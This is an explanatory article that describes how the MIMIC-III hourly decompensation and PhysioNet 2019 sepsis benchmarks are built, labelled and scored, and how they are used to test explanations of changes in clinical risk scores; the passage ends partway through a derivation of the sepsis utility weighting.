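# MIMIC-III decompensation and PhysioNet 2019 sepsis as tests of explanations for continuously updated risk scores

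## Hourly risk scores and what it means to explain a change in them

MIMIC-III decompensation and PhysioNet 2019 sepsis are two prediction tasks that use the records of intensive-care patients. In the first, a model estimates every hour whether a patient will die within the next 24 hours. The task uses death as a proxy for decompensation, or rapid physiological decline. In the second, a model estimates every hour whether a patient is about to develop sepsis, which is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. MIMIC-III holds records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012, and researchers can obtain it under a data-use agreement. The sepsis records come from a 2019 competition on PhysioNet, an online archive of physiological data. For years researchers used both tasks to compare the accuracy of models. Since 2025 they have also used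 them to test methods that explain why a patient's risk score changed from one hour to the next.

### From bedside measurements to an hourly score

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats the sickest patients in a hospital, many of them on ventilators or on drugs that maintain their blood pressure. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017), which defined the decompensation task, reports that between 10% and 29% of ICU patients die, depending on age and illness. Staff record what they do and measure in the electronic health record, the hospital's running digital file on the patient. Vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation arrive often, many straight from a monitor. Laboratory results arrive only when a clinician orders a test, perhaps a few times a day, so some variables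 in the record have many values and others are mostly blank.

Hospitals were reducing such data to a single number long before machine learning. An early warning score, such as the National Early Warning Score used throughout the United Kingdom, gives points for each abnormal vital sign and adds them up. Nurses had to be able to calculate these scores by hand, so the scores use a few vital signs and simple thresholds. If the total is bad enough, staff call a rapid-response team. Researchers usually judge an early warning score by how well it predicts death within a fixed time, often 24 hours, and Harutyunyan and colleagues based the label for their decompensation task on that practice.

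A machine-learning model replaces the table of points with a function that it fits to many thousands of past stays. The result is online prediction: a new prediction each time new data arrive, using only the data available by then. Picture the stay as a grid X with one row per hour and one column per variable. At hour T the model f receives the last W rows and returns a risk between 0 and 1:

p(T) = f(X(T−W+1), …, X(T))

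Those W rows are the lookback window. Each hour the window moves down one row, adding the newest hour and dropping the oldest. Yèche, Dresdner and colleagues (2021) set W to 48 hours in *Neighborhood Contrastive Learning Applied to Online Patient Monitoring*. Their data has 42 columns for decompensation and 40 for sepsis, so each score is computed from roughly 2,000 numbers. A fixed window is optional, and Harutyunyan and colleagues gave their models all the data since admission.

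The horizon is how far ahead an event can be and still count as a positive. It is 24 hours for decompensation and up to 6 or 12 hours for sepsis, depending on who prepared the data.

Most models need a value in every cell of the hourly grid, but the record has many gaps. Forward-filling, the usual remedy, copies the last recorded value into each following hour until a new one arrives. If the laboratory reports a patient's lactate at 06:00 and again at 14:00, the model at 13:00 receives a seven-hour-old result in the same form as a fresh heart rate. An explanation of the 13:00 score may therefore attribute part of the score to a 13:00 lactate measurement that nobody took. Where no earlier value existed, Yèche and colleagues inserted the average of the training data, while Harutyunyan and colleagues inserted a preset "normal" value. Harutyunyan and colleagues also added a yes-or-no column for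 each variable to mark which entries were real measurements.

### Accuracy when the event is rare

Most hours in an ICU are not followed by death or sepsis. In Harutyunyan and colleagues' decompensation task, 2.06% of hours are positive. This makes accuracy hard to summarize in one number, so papers on these tasks usually report two measures.

The ROC curve plots the share of positive hours that trigger an alarm against the share of negative hours that do, at every possible alarm threshold. The area under it (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive hour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of alarms that are correct, against recall, the share of positive hours that trigger an alarm. Random guessing gives an area under this curve (AUPRC) of about the positive rate, which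 is 0.02 here.

When positives are rare, a model can have a high AUROC and a low AUPRC. In 100,000 patient-hours with 2,000 positives, for example, a threshold might catch 80% of the positives and flag 10% of the negatives. Those rates look respectable on a ROC curve, but they produce 1,600 true alarms and 9,800 false ones, a precision of 14%. In practice, one network that Yèche and colleagues trained directly on the labels reached an AUROC of 0.906 and an AUPRC of 0.343 on decompensation. The same design reached 0.789 and 0.076 on sepsis.

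So AUPRC better reflects the burden of false alarms, but it is not the better measure in general, though many papers say it is. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that correcting a ranking mistake raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the mistake occurs, but raises AUPRC more when the mistake is among the highest scores. If missing a dying patient is far worse than a false alarm, mistakes at low scores matter most, however rare the event. The paper also shows that AUPRC can favor improvements in groups of patients where the event is more common.

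Both measures depend only on how the model ranks the hours, so neither reflects calibration, which is whether events given a 50% risk happen half the time. Harutyunyan and colleagues found calibration worse in their decompensation models than in their models of death in hospital. Below, a "50% risk" is a model's output, which may not match how often such patients fall ill.

### The same score with two meanings

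Even an accurate risk score is hard for a clinician to act on if it is "detached from the signals behind it", in the words of *SepsisLens* (2026), a paper on sepsis warning. The common response is attribution, which assigns each measurement a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. Many methods give the number a sign, positive if the measurement raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

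But which output should the attributions add up to? Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Delta-XAI* that a sepsis risk of 50% means improvement if the patient was at 90% before, and possibly severe deterioration if the patient was at 10%. The table applies this to an invented score that starts at 10 percentage points and adds more for high lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen) and for low blood pressure.

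| | 10:00 | 11:00 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, lactate | +45 | +30 | −15 |
| Patient A, blood pressure | +35 | +10 | −25 |
| **Patient A, risk** | **90%** | **50%** | **−40** |
| Patient B, lactate | 0 | +30 | +30 |
| Patient B, blood pressure | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| **Patient B, risk** | **10%** | **50%** | **+40** |

At 11:00, the explanation of the score is the same for both patients. Lactate contributes most, blood pressure comes second, and both raise the risk. The prediction change is the difference between the same patient's scores at two times, and its explanation differs between the two patients. Patient A's score has fallen mainly because blood pressure has recovered, while Patient B's has risen mainly because lactate has climbed. A doctor who read only the explanation of the score would learn nothing about A's recovery.

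Kim and colleagues illustrate a similar case over three hours, in which the risk rises from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%. At the third hour, a conventional explanation still points to the measurements that raised the risk to 90%, because they remain in the window and keep the score high. The case is an illustration rather than the output of a real method, but the logic is sound. The invented score in the table is easy to split among measurements because it is a plain sum. A neural network does not compute a plain sum, so dividing a change in its prediction among measurements requires a dedicated method.

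The clinical argument for explaining changes is older. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, observed that many patients are in hospital because their risk is high. Staff learn to ignore alarms that keep repeating about a risk that stays high, whereas a recent rise is more likely to call for action. One example they suggested was an alert when the predicted risk of death has grown by at least half and now exceeds 0.2. By then, dozens or hundreds of entries may have been added to the record since the doctor last saw the patient, and a useful explanation picks out the few that matter.

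Their temperature example shows why the choice of comparison matters. A patient now has a fever of 102°F (38.9°C). Changing that figure slightly would barely alter the risk, so a method that tests only small changes would assign temperature little importance. If the method instead compares the fever with the 98°F (36.7°C) recorded at the doctor's last visit, the path between the two values crosses the fever threshold, where the risk may jump. An attribution method's result therefore depends on its baseline input, the reference it compares with the real input.

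The explanation also depends on which times are compared. Hardt and colleagues compared later scores with the one at 12 hours after admission, when they assumed the doctor had finished morning rounds. Kim and colleagues mostly compare adjacent hours. A patient can be worse than at rounds but better than an hour ago, and each comparison then needs its own explanation. The score can also change during an hour without new measurements, because the window has moved forward and the model may respond late to something older.

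### The model, the doctor and the disease

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it agrees with medical knowledge. An attribution can have one without the other. The distinction comes from the language-processing researchers Jacovi and Goldberg. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) recounts their argument that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement.

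*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes a scorecard for developers of medical AI that rates plausibility separately from what the paper calls fidelity. The scorecard also covers consistency (whether similar inputs get similar explanations) and usefulness to the person doing the task. The researchers tested two methods that highlight regions of an image, using one model that detects lesions in synthetic mammograms. One method's highlights fell on the known lesions much more often than the other's. Because both methods explained the same model, this difference in plausibility came from the methods and is not evidence of how well the model reasons.

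A third matter is what made the patient ill. In Hardt and colleagues' data, a tidal volume (the amount of air in one breath) of 500 ml was associated with a high risk of death, although 500 ml is a normal value. This is partly because staff record tidal volume only for patients on a ventilator, who are sicker to begin with. But the association persisted among ventilated patients alone. Doctors can set a ventilator to deliver a fixed volume, commonly 500 ml, or a fixed pressure, and they choose fixed volume more often in serious cases.

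Suppose a model learns this pattern and an explanation lists the 500 ml reading as a reason for the high score. The explanation is faithful, but it looks implausible to a doctor because the value is normal. It also doesn't identify a cause, since switching the ventilator to its other mode might lower the score without changing the disease.

The danger is clearer with norepinephrine, a drug that doctors give to patients in shock. It is associated with a high risk of death even though it reduces that risk. An explanation attributing a higher score to norepinephrine could be faithful to the model, but anyone who read it as a statement about the patient's body would conclude that the drug was doing harm. Laboratory tests have a milder form of the same problem, because clinicians often order a test only because they are already worried, and a model can learn from that worry as well as from the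 result.

Hardt and colleagues dealt with this by prioritizing explanations that clinicians could understand. They allowed only vital signs and an approved list of laboratory tests to appear, excluding, for instance, a measure of variation in red-cell size that models often use but doctors do not understand well. They also generated the explanations from different models than the one that raised the alerts, and conceded that the explanations might not be faithful to the alerts. Medical students and an ICU doctor then rated the clinical utility of the results. These ratings are good evidence of what clinicians find helpful, but they do not show whether the explanations described the model that raised the alerts.

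### How the two tasks came to be paired

Hardt and colleagues used only MIMIC-III, with death at any point in the hospital stay as the event. *Set Functions for Time Series*, a paper on models for irregular measurements from the same year (2019), used both MIMIC-III and the PhysioNet sepsis data, but only the sepsis task was online, with predictions updated as new data arrived. On MIMIC-III, it predicted death in hospital once per patient, from the first 48 hours of the stay.

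Yèche and colleagues appear to have been the first to pair hourly decompensation with hourly sepsis, in a 2021 study of contrastive learning rather than explanation. Contrastive learning trains a network to give related pieces of data similar internal representations, and here the related pieces were stretches of time from the same patient's stay. They chose the two datasets because both were well known, openly available and already had online monitoring tasks.

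Research on explanations first used these tasks in July 2025, when Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, used both to test a method for explaining changes in predictions. They noted that earlier methods for explaining time-series models had mostly been tested on tasks with one prediction per patient, especially MIMIC-III mortality, even when the methods were designed for continuous monitoring. In November 2025, *Delta-XAI* used the same two tasks to compare fourteen existing methods adapted to explain changes. Changhun Kim and Yechan Mun of the medical-AI company AITRICS lead both papers, so the early evidence on these tasks comes largely from one group. It also answers a different question from the one Hardt and colleagues asked their raters. Both 2025 papers rank methods mainly by faithfulness, which they test by replacing the measurements a method identifies as important and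 recording how much the model's output changes. They discuss agreement with medical knowledge only for selected cases.

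## How MIMIC-III records become hourly decompensation labels

MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a database of records made during routine care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assembled it. The database covers 53,423 ICU stays by 38,597 patients aged 16 or over, as well as several thousand newborns. Among the adults, 3.6% of stays in cardiac surgery recovery ended in death, compared with 10.5% in the medical ICU. The middle half of adult stays lasted between 1.2 and 4.6 days.

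An average hospital admission produced 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory results. Nurses verified and documented vital signs about once an hour, so an hourly grid is roughly as fine as the charting. The hospital used two record systems during those years, Philips CareVue and iMDsoft MetaVision, and the MIMIC-III team merged most of their contents.

To hide patients' identities, the team shifted all of a patient's dates by the same random offset, so the stays appear to take place between 2100 and 2200. The shift preserves the intervals between events, so researchers can still compute a label such as "dies within 24 hours", which depends only on those intervals. Access is free, but a researcher must first complete a course on protecting research participants and sign the data-use agreement. Approval takes at least a week.

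### From the database to 42,276 stays

Harutyunyan and colleagues published the code that turns this database into their benchmark, so anyone with access can rebuild the same dataset. The code starts from more than 60,000 ICU stays. It drops every patient under 18, because children's physiology differs so much from adults'. It also drops every hospital admission with more than one ICU stay or a transfer between units, because it is unclear which stay the outcome of such an admission belongs to. That leaves 42,276 stays of 33,798 patients. (Yèche and colleagues describe the benchmark as having more than 50,000 stays of 38,000 patients, but those appear to be the adult totals before the exclusions.)

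The benchmark drops admissions with multiple ICU stays, so it excludes clear cases of decompensation in which a patient leaves the ICU, gets worse on an ordinary ward and has to return.

The remaining stays have over 250 million events, each a single measurement, observation or treatment. Each event should have an identifier for the hospital admission and another for the ICU stay. The code discards events with no admission identifier. If only the stay identifier is missing, the code recovers it from the admission, which is safe because each remaining admission has exactly one ICU stay. This matching step removes 45 million events.

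The code then keeps only 17 variables, a subset of those in an earlier PhysioNet competition on predicting death in hospital. It merges entries that record the same variable in different ways. Body weight, for example, appears in the database under eight item numbers and in kilograms, pounds and ounces, and the code converts all the entries to kilograms. It also removes extreme outliers. About 31 million events remain, roughly one in seven of those that passed the matching step.

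The table lists the 17 variables with their preset "normal" values.

| | Variables and preset values |
|---|---|
| Circulation | heart rate 86; systolic blood pressure 118, diastolic 59, mean 77; capillary refill 0 (normal) |
| Breathing | breathing rate 19; oxygen saturation 98%; fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air 0.21 (room air) |
| Consciousness (Glasgow Coma Scale) | eye opening 4; verbal response 5; motor response 6; total 15 (fully alert) |
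| Blood chemistry | glucose 128; pH 7.4 |
| Body | temperature 36.6°C; height 170 cm; weight 81 kg |

Some of these values look more typical of an ICU patient than of a healthy person. For instance, a fasting glucose of 128 mg/dL is above the normal range.

The list has no lactate, no measure of kidney function, no white-cell count and no drugs, so an explanation of a model trained on this benchmark can never include lactate or norepinephrine, however important either was to the patient. If a drug raised a patient's blood pressure, the model receives the higher pressure but no record of the drug.

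Finally, the code sets aside a fixed test set of 15% of the patients, or 5,070 people with 6,328 stays. It splits the data by patient, so no one has stays in both the training and test data. Harutyunyan and colleagues used 15% of the remaining patients for validation, the step where researchers choose between versions of a model before the final test. They asked other researchers to use the test data as rarely as possible, because repeated use of a public test set gradually tunes models to it.

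### A label for every hour

Labelling begins four hours after admission to the ICU, so that every prediction has at least a little data behind it, and ends when the patient dies or leaves. At each hour t the label is

d(t) = 1 if the patient dies within 24 hours after t, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a patient dies 60 hours after admission. The label is 0 through hour 35, when death is 25 hours away, and 1 from hour 36, when death is 24 hours away. The patient contributes 32 negative hours (4 to 35) and 24 positive ones (36 to 59). A patient who died at hour 20 would have only positive labels, and a survivor would have only negative ones.

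The label changes at hour 36 because the patient dies a day later, and the patient's heart rate and blood pressure may be the same as an hour before. A model that matched the labels perfectly would raise its risk from 0% to 100% between hours 35 and 36, and there might be no change at the bedside to explain that rise. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge that predicting death departs from the core meaning of decompensation, but they considered it the closest substitute for which MIMIC-III has precise labels.

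The rule produces 2,908,414 labelled hours for training and validation and 523,208 for testing. Of these, 70,696 (2.06%) are positive. *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression* (2024), which uses the same data, reports 49,261 positives for training, 11,752 for validation and 9,683 for testing, which sum to the published total. The positive rate in the test set is slightly lower than the overall rate, at 1.85%. Song, Rajan and colleagues (2017), in *Attend and Diagnose*, give a positive rate of 4.2% for the same number of hours, which is inconsistent with these counts.

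A patient who dies contributes at most about 24 positive hours, so the 9,683 positives among the half a million test hours could come from as few as 400 or so deaths. The training positives could likewise come from little more than 2,000 deaths. This may help explain why Harutyunyan and colleagues found that even small networks overfit the task, meaning they learn details of the training patients that do not apply to new ones.

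### What the model receives

For their neural networks, Harutyunyan and colleagues divided each stay into one-hour bins. If a bin holds several measurements of the same variable, the code keeps the last. A drop in blood pressure at 14:10 that recovers by 14:50 is therefore missing from the network's input. They also tried bins of 0.8 hours, which did not improve the results.

Preset values then fill the grid before the first measurement, forward-filling covers the gaps after it, and a yes-or-no flag marks real measurements. Suppose a patient's first pH result arrives at hour 20 and is 7.21, which is dangerously acidic. The network receives 7.4 with the flag at 0 through hour 19, 7.21 with the flag at 1 at hour 20, and 7.21 with the flag at 0 from hour 21 until the next result. The input drops sharply at hour 20 even if the patient's blood had been acidic since admission.

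Each hour becomes 76 numbers. Seventeen are the flags, and 12 are continuous variables such as heart rate, which the code rescales by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The other 47 encode capillary refill (how quickly color returns to pressed skin) and the four entries of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside score of consciousness. Each possible value of these five categorical variables has its own column, which holds a 1 when that value applies and a 0 otherwise.

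Some of this information is redundant. The total coma score is the sum of its three parts, and mean blood pressure can be estimated closely from the systolic and diastolic pressures. Two networks could therefore make nearly the same predictions while relying on different columns, and faithful explanations of them would differ.

Because these networks receive everything since admission, the input at hour 36 is 36 rows of 76 numbers, or 2,736 in all.

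### The baselines and their mistakes

The simplest baseline is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It needs an input of fixed size, so Harutyunyan and colleagues summarized the patient's history instead of supplying the grid. For each of the 17 variables, they computed six statistics (the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements) over seven periods (the whole history and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%). That makes 714 inputs. Because they include the number of measurements, even this model's predictions can reflect how closely staff were watching a patient.

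The other baselines are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process the grid one hour at a time and update a memory at each step. The standard version takes in all 76 numbers together. The channel-wise version passes each variable and its flag through a separate small LSTM, then combines the results with another LSTM. The separate networks are meant to make it easier to store information specific to one variable, such as the highest heart rate so far.

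*Memory-Gated Recurrent Networks* (2020) reprints the published scores. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.870 and an AUPRC of 0.214, the standard LSTM 0.892 and 0.324, and the channel-wise LSTM 0.906 and 0.333. The standard LSTM's AUROC was only 0.022 higher than logistic regression's, but its AUPRC was about 50% higher. AUPRC gives extra weight to mistakes among the highest scores, so the LSTM's advantage is probably mostly in telling dying patients from others who also look very ill.

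The best baseline added hourly supervision, which the paper calls deep supervision. In ordinary training, each example is a patient's history up to one hour, with one label at the end. With hourly supervision the network goes through a stay once, makes a prediction at every hour and learns from all the labels together. The quantity that training minimizes for a stay of T hours is

L = (1/T) × Σ CE(d(t), p(t)),

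where p(t) is the predicted risk and CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. This required one change to the channel-wise design. Its small LSTMs normally run through the history both forward and backward. That is harmless when the history stops at the hour of the prediction, but if the network runs through the whole stay at once, the backward pass would carry later measurements into earlier predictions. The version with hourly supervision therefore runs forward only.

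It reached an AUROC of 0.91 and beat every other baseline by a margin that Harutyunyan and colleagues call significant. To test significance, they resampled the test set 1,000 times with replacement and counted how often one model beat another. They used 10,000 resamples for the tasks with one prediction per stay and said that fewer were enough here because the test set is much bigger. It is much bigger only when measured in hours, so they appear to have resampled hours instead of patients. Neighboring hours from one patient are nearly identical, so treating them as independent makes small differences between models look more certain than they are.

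The paper assesses calibration only by eye, from plots of predicted risk against the actual death rate. The LSTMs were better calibrated than logistic regression, although a standard correction applied afterwards can largely fix logistic regression's calibration. Calibration was poorer on this task than on predicting death in hospital, which Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute to the rarity of positives.

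One figure in the paper shows the model's behavior better than any of the scores. It plots the best model's predictions over the last 100 hours of the stay for 100 randomly chosen test patients who died in the ICU and another 100 test patients. Each row is a patient, and darker cells mean higher risk. With a perfect model, the rows of the patients who died would be white until the last 24 hours and then dark, and the other rows would be white throughout.

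The model rarely gave a false alarm for patients who lived. For many of those who died, the predicted risk was already high days before death. For many others, the predicted risk rose only in the last few hours, and for a few it was still low in the final hour. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that a model with an AUROC of 0.91 can still make "trivial mistakes".

The 24-hour rule counts a warning three days before a death as an error, though a doctor might welcome it. When a patient's score rises also affects how much there is to test in an explanation of prediction changes. A score that climbs in the last few hours provides a large change to explain, while one that has been high for days provides very little, even though both are equally high by the end.

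### Why long stays count for more

Harutyunyan and colleagues pool all test hours to compute each score, because they wanted to measure accuracy per prediction instead of per patient. Patients with longer stays therefore have more influence on the score. A stay at the lower quartile for the whole database (1.2 days) yields about 25 labels and one at the upper quartile (4.6 days) about 106, so the longer stay counts roughly four times as much. The median adult stay in MIMIC-III lasts only about 50 hours, but a minority of very long stays raise the benchmark's average to 81 labelled hours per stay.

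The extra hours from long stays are almost all negative. A patient who dies on day 20 contributes no more positive hours than one who dies on day 3, but adds more than 400 extra negative ones. AUROC compares positive hours with negative hours, so it largely compares patients close to death with patients who have been in intensive care for a long time. If the model wrongly gives a long-stay patient a high score for 30 hours in a row, that counts as 30 false alarms, though staff might experience it as one.

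The formula for hourly supervision divides by T, the length of the stay, so every stay counts equally in training but not in the test. Any evaluation of explanations on this task must also choose how to weight stays. Drawing patients first and then hours avoids the bias toward long stays that comes from drawing hours at random from the pool.

### Scores since 2019

Later researchers have raised the scores slowly. Song and colleagues, who used the benchmark's first version (2017), had already replaced the LSTM with attention, which lets a network weigh all the hours in its input directly instead of passing a memory from one hour to the next. Their network used only the last 24 hours of data but still matched or slightly beat an LSTM. It did best when trained on all four of the benchmark's tasks together (the others are death in hospital, remaining length of stay and diagnosis). *Memory-Gated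 Recurrent Networks* kept a separate memory for each variable and its flag, much as the channel-wise LSTM does, but with a simpler design. Yèche and colleagues got their best result when they used the decompensation labels in contrastive learning.

The most useful recent comparison is in *Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning for Online Clinical Time-Series Applications* (Baldenweg, Burger and colleagues, 2024), which keeps the benchmark's variables, patient split and labels. The best supervised model it lists, by Husmann and colleagues (2022), also uses doctors' and nurses' notes.

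| Model | Input | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, four tasks together (Song and colleagues) | measurements | 0.908 | 0.327 |
| Separate memories (*Memory-Gated Recurrent Networks*) | measurements | 0.911 | 0.347 |
| Contrastive learning with labels (Yèche and colleagues) | measurements | 0.909 | 0.371 |
| Husmann and colleagues | measurements and notes | 0.922 | 0.397 |
| Matching to text, no label training (Baldenweg and colleagues) | measurements | 0.874 | 0.309 |

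AUROC has barely changed among models that use only measurements. AUPRC has improved more, from 0.333 for the channel-wise LSTM to 0.371, but even then only a little over a third of alarms are correct on average across the possible thresholds. Adding notes helps further, but as Baldenweg and colleagues point out, a note becomes available only after a clinician has examined the patient's data and written it, which makes notes less suitable for a score that updates every hour.

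More patients of the same kind might not help much either. When Yèche and colleagues trained an ordinary network on half of the labelled data, its AUPRC fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. That fits the idea that the 17 variables and the label now limit the scores, though a better network design might still raise them.

The most surprising result, in the last row of the table, comes from a network that Baldenweg and colleagues trained to match stretches of measurements with notes written at around the same time. To make a prediction, they tested whether a patient's recent measurements matched phrases like "patient died" more closely than phrases like "patient survived". The network never trained on a decompensation label, yet its AUPRC was well above that of logistic regression. The researchers did use the labels to decide which kinds of notes to include and when to stop training.

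Some newer work changes the task. *LLM4EHR* (2026), which uses a language model to relate measurements to other medical events, predicts every five hours, leaves out the first and last 24 hours of the stay and defines decompensation differently. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those in the table.

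## How PhysioNet 2019 records become hourly sepsis labels

The sepsis task comes from the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, a yearly competition in which teams submit programs that analyze medical data. By 2019 researchers had published many programs for predicting sepsis, but they had tested them on different patients, with different definitions of sepsis and different measures of success, so nobody could say which worked best. The organizers, Reyna, Josef and colleagues, gave every team the same data, the same definition and a new scoring system (*Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, 2020). They wanted early warnings because studies cited on PhysioNet's page for the challenge (2019) link each hour of delayed treatment to a rise in mortality of roughly 4–8%.

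### Three hospital systems and 40 variables

The records come from intensive care units in three US hospital systems, labeled A, B and C. System A is Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of MIMIC-III. System B is Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, and the organizers have not named System C. The organizers say the records come from the previous decade, and MIMIC-III runs to 2012, so some System A patients may be in both datasets.

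Anyone can download the 40,336 public records without the course and signed agreement that MIMIC-III requires. These records all come from hospital systems A and B. The organizers kept more patients from A and B, and all patients from hospital system C, as hidden test sets.

The number of hidden patients is unclear, but it is probably 22,761. That figure is in the organizers' conference paper, whereas the journal article of the same name has 24,819, and the difference is not explained in either. Two of the organizers, Reyna and Clifford, used the lower figure again in a later study, *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (2020).

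| Public data | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 20,336 | 20,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 1,790 (8.8%) | 1,142 (5.7%) |
| Vital signs and laboratory results | 5.54 million | 4.95 million |
| Share of possible entries filled | 20.6% | 19.1% |

Reyna and colleagues also report 739,663 hourly rows for A and 684,508 for B, but the percentages in the last line of the table imply about 790,000 and 762,000 rows, or 38 to 39 hours per patient.

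Each row covers one hour and has 40 variables. Eight are vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen saturation, three blood pressures and the carbon dioxide in exhaled breath. Another 26 are laboratory values, including lactate, the white-cell count, creatinine (a measure of kidney function), bilirubin (a measure of liver function) and platelets (which help blood to clot). None of these five is in the decompensation benchmark.

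The last six variables, which the organizers call demographic, are age, sex, two flags for a medical or surgical ICU, the time between hospital and ICU admission, and the number of hours since ICU admission. The last of these goes up by one every hour. A model's risk score can therefore change without any new measurement, and an explanation of the change may have to attribute part of it to elapsed time.

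If a monitor recorded several heart rates in an hour, the organizers kept the median, so a brief spike usually disappears. (The decompensation code keeps the last value instead.) They also merged equivalent tests, such as hemoglobin measured in serum and in arterial blood.

The PhysioNet 2019 organizers deliberately left gaps and errors in the data. Staff updated most vital signs hourly and most laboratory values about once a day, so an average hourly row has only about seven of the 34 possible measurements. The decompensation benchmark supplies preset values for such gaps, but each research group using the PhysioNet data must decide how to fill them. Two groups can therefore test explanations on the same patients with different inputs.

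The organizers excluded patients with less than eight hours of ICU data and patients whose sepsis began less than four hours after they entered the ICU. They ended each record when the patient left the ICU, or after two weeks if that came sooner.

### How the rule dates the onset of sepsis

No single test detects sepsis, so the organizers turned its 2016 clinical definition, Sepsis-3, into a rule a computer can apply to a patient's record. The rule combines the time doctors suspected infection with the time the patient's organ function worsened.

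The time of suspected infection, t_suspicion, is that of the first intravenous antibiotics or the first blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood), whichever is earlier. If the antibiotics came first, staff must have taken the culture within 24 hours. If the culture came first, a doctor must have ordered antibiotics within 72 hours. The patient must also have received antibiotics for at least 72 hours in a row.

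The time of organ failure, t_SOFA, is when the patient's SOFA score has risen by two points within 24 hours. The score gives zero to four points for each of six systems: lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys.

The onset time is then

t_sepsis = min(t_suspicion, t_SOFA), provided that t_suspicion − 24 ≤ t_SOFA ≤ t_suspicion + 12.

If the SOFA rise falls outside that range, the patient counts as not having sepsis.

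Suppose a patient has a two-point SOFA rise at hour 48, starts antibiotics at hour 50 and has a blood culture at hour 52. Suspicion of infection dates from hour 50, so the SOFA rise must fall between hours 26 and 62 to count. Hour 48 is within that range and earlier than hour 50, so it is the onset time. If the SOFA score had risen at hour 58 instead, the onset time would be hour 50, and if it had risen at hour 25, the patient would not count as septic.

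The patient must also stay on antibiotics until at least hour 122. If doctors stopped the drugs at hour 100 because the cultures were negative, the whole record would count as free of sepsis. The label at hour 42 therefore depends partly on what doctors do more than three days later. Researchers disagree about how well such rules identify sepsis.

The public labels turn positive six hours before onset:

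y(t) = 1 if t ≥ t_sepsis − 6, and 0 otherwise.

For the example patient, the label is 0 through hour 41 and 1 from hour 42 to the end of the record. The positive hours include some after sepsis has begun, so a model trained on them learns to recognize existing sepsis as well as to predict it. A patient whose sepsis began at hour 5 has a positive label in every row.

Neither antibiotics nor blood cultures are among the 40 variables. The data include some components of the SOFA score, such as platelets, bilirubin, creatinine and mean blood pressure, but not the coma scale, urine output or drugs that raise blood pressure. An explanation of a sepsis score can therefore include falling platelets, but not the antibiotics that helped set the hour of onset.

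### What an alarm is worth

Each program had to report a risk and a yes-or-no prediction for every hour. The organizers ranked programs by a utility score based on the yes-or-no predictions, which are in effect alarms. The score gives points for each hour according to whether the program raised an alarm, whether the patient developed sepsis and how far away the onset was. The organizers did not use AUROC because it does not account for how early an alarm comes.

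For a patient with sepsis, let h be the number of hours since onset, so that h is negative before it. The points for that hour are:

- with an alarm, −0.05 if h is below −12; (h + 12)/6 if h is between −12 and −6; and (3 − h)/9 if h is between −6 and 3
- without an alarm, 0 if h is −6 or lower; and −2(h + 6)/9 if h is between −6 and 3

For a patient who never develops sepsis, an alarm costs 0.05 points and silence costs nothing.

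The reward for an alarm rises to its maximum of 1 six hours before onset, then falls to 0 by three hours after onset. Over those nine hours, the penalty for not raising an alarm grows from 0 to 2. The table applies the formulas to the example patient, whose sepsis began at hour 48.

| Hour | Points with an alarm | Points without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 48 | 0.33 | −1.33 |
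| 50 | 0.11 | −1.78 |

The alarm at hour 30 receives a small penalty because it comes 18 hours before onset, which the organizers consider too early to be useful. An alarm at hour 50 receives almost no reward, but it avoids a large penalty. An alarm at hour 55 receives no reward because the rewards end at hour 51.

The total adds up the points over every patient s and hour t:

U_total = Σ_s Σ_t U(s, t).

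The organizers then rescale it so that scores from different sets of patients are easier to read:

U_normalized = (U_total − U_silent) / (U_best − U_silent).

Here U_silent is the total for a program that never raises an alarm, and U_best is the highest possible total. A perfect program scores 1, a silent one scores 0, and one whose false alarms outweigh its correct ones scores below 0.

These values penalize false alarms only lightly. For the example patient, well-timed alarms would earn 7.5 points in total and raising no alarms would lose 10, a difference of 17.5 points. It would take 350 hours of false alarms to lose that many points, or about nine average stays with the alarm on throughout. Raising alarms for every patient would still lose points, because the public data have about 13 patients without sepsis for each one with it.

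Reyna and colleagues say a hospital could choose other values to suit its priorities. Like the pooled decompensation scores, the utility score counts hours instead of patients. *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024) uses the same values but adds measures closer to what staff would notice, such as the share of hospital visits with at least one alarm and the median hours of warning.

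### What training for the score does to a model

A model normally learns by reducing its errors on the labels, and the utility score is not an error count. But one of the competing teams, Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry, in *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees with Optimal Sample Weighting* (2019), proved that maximizing utility is the same as minimizing a weighted count of errors. For each patient-hour i, let

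γ(i) = U(i, alarm) − U(i, no alarm).

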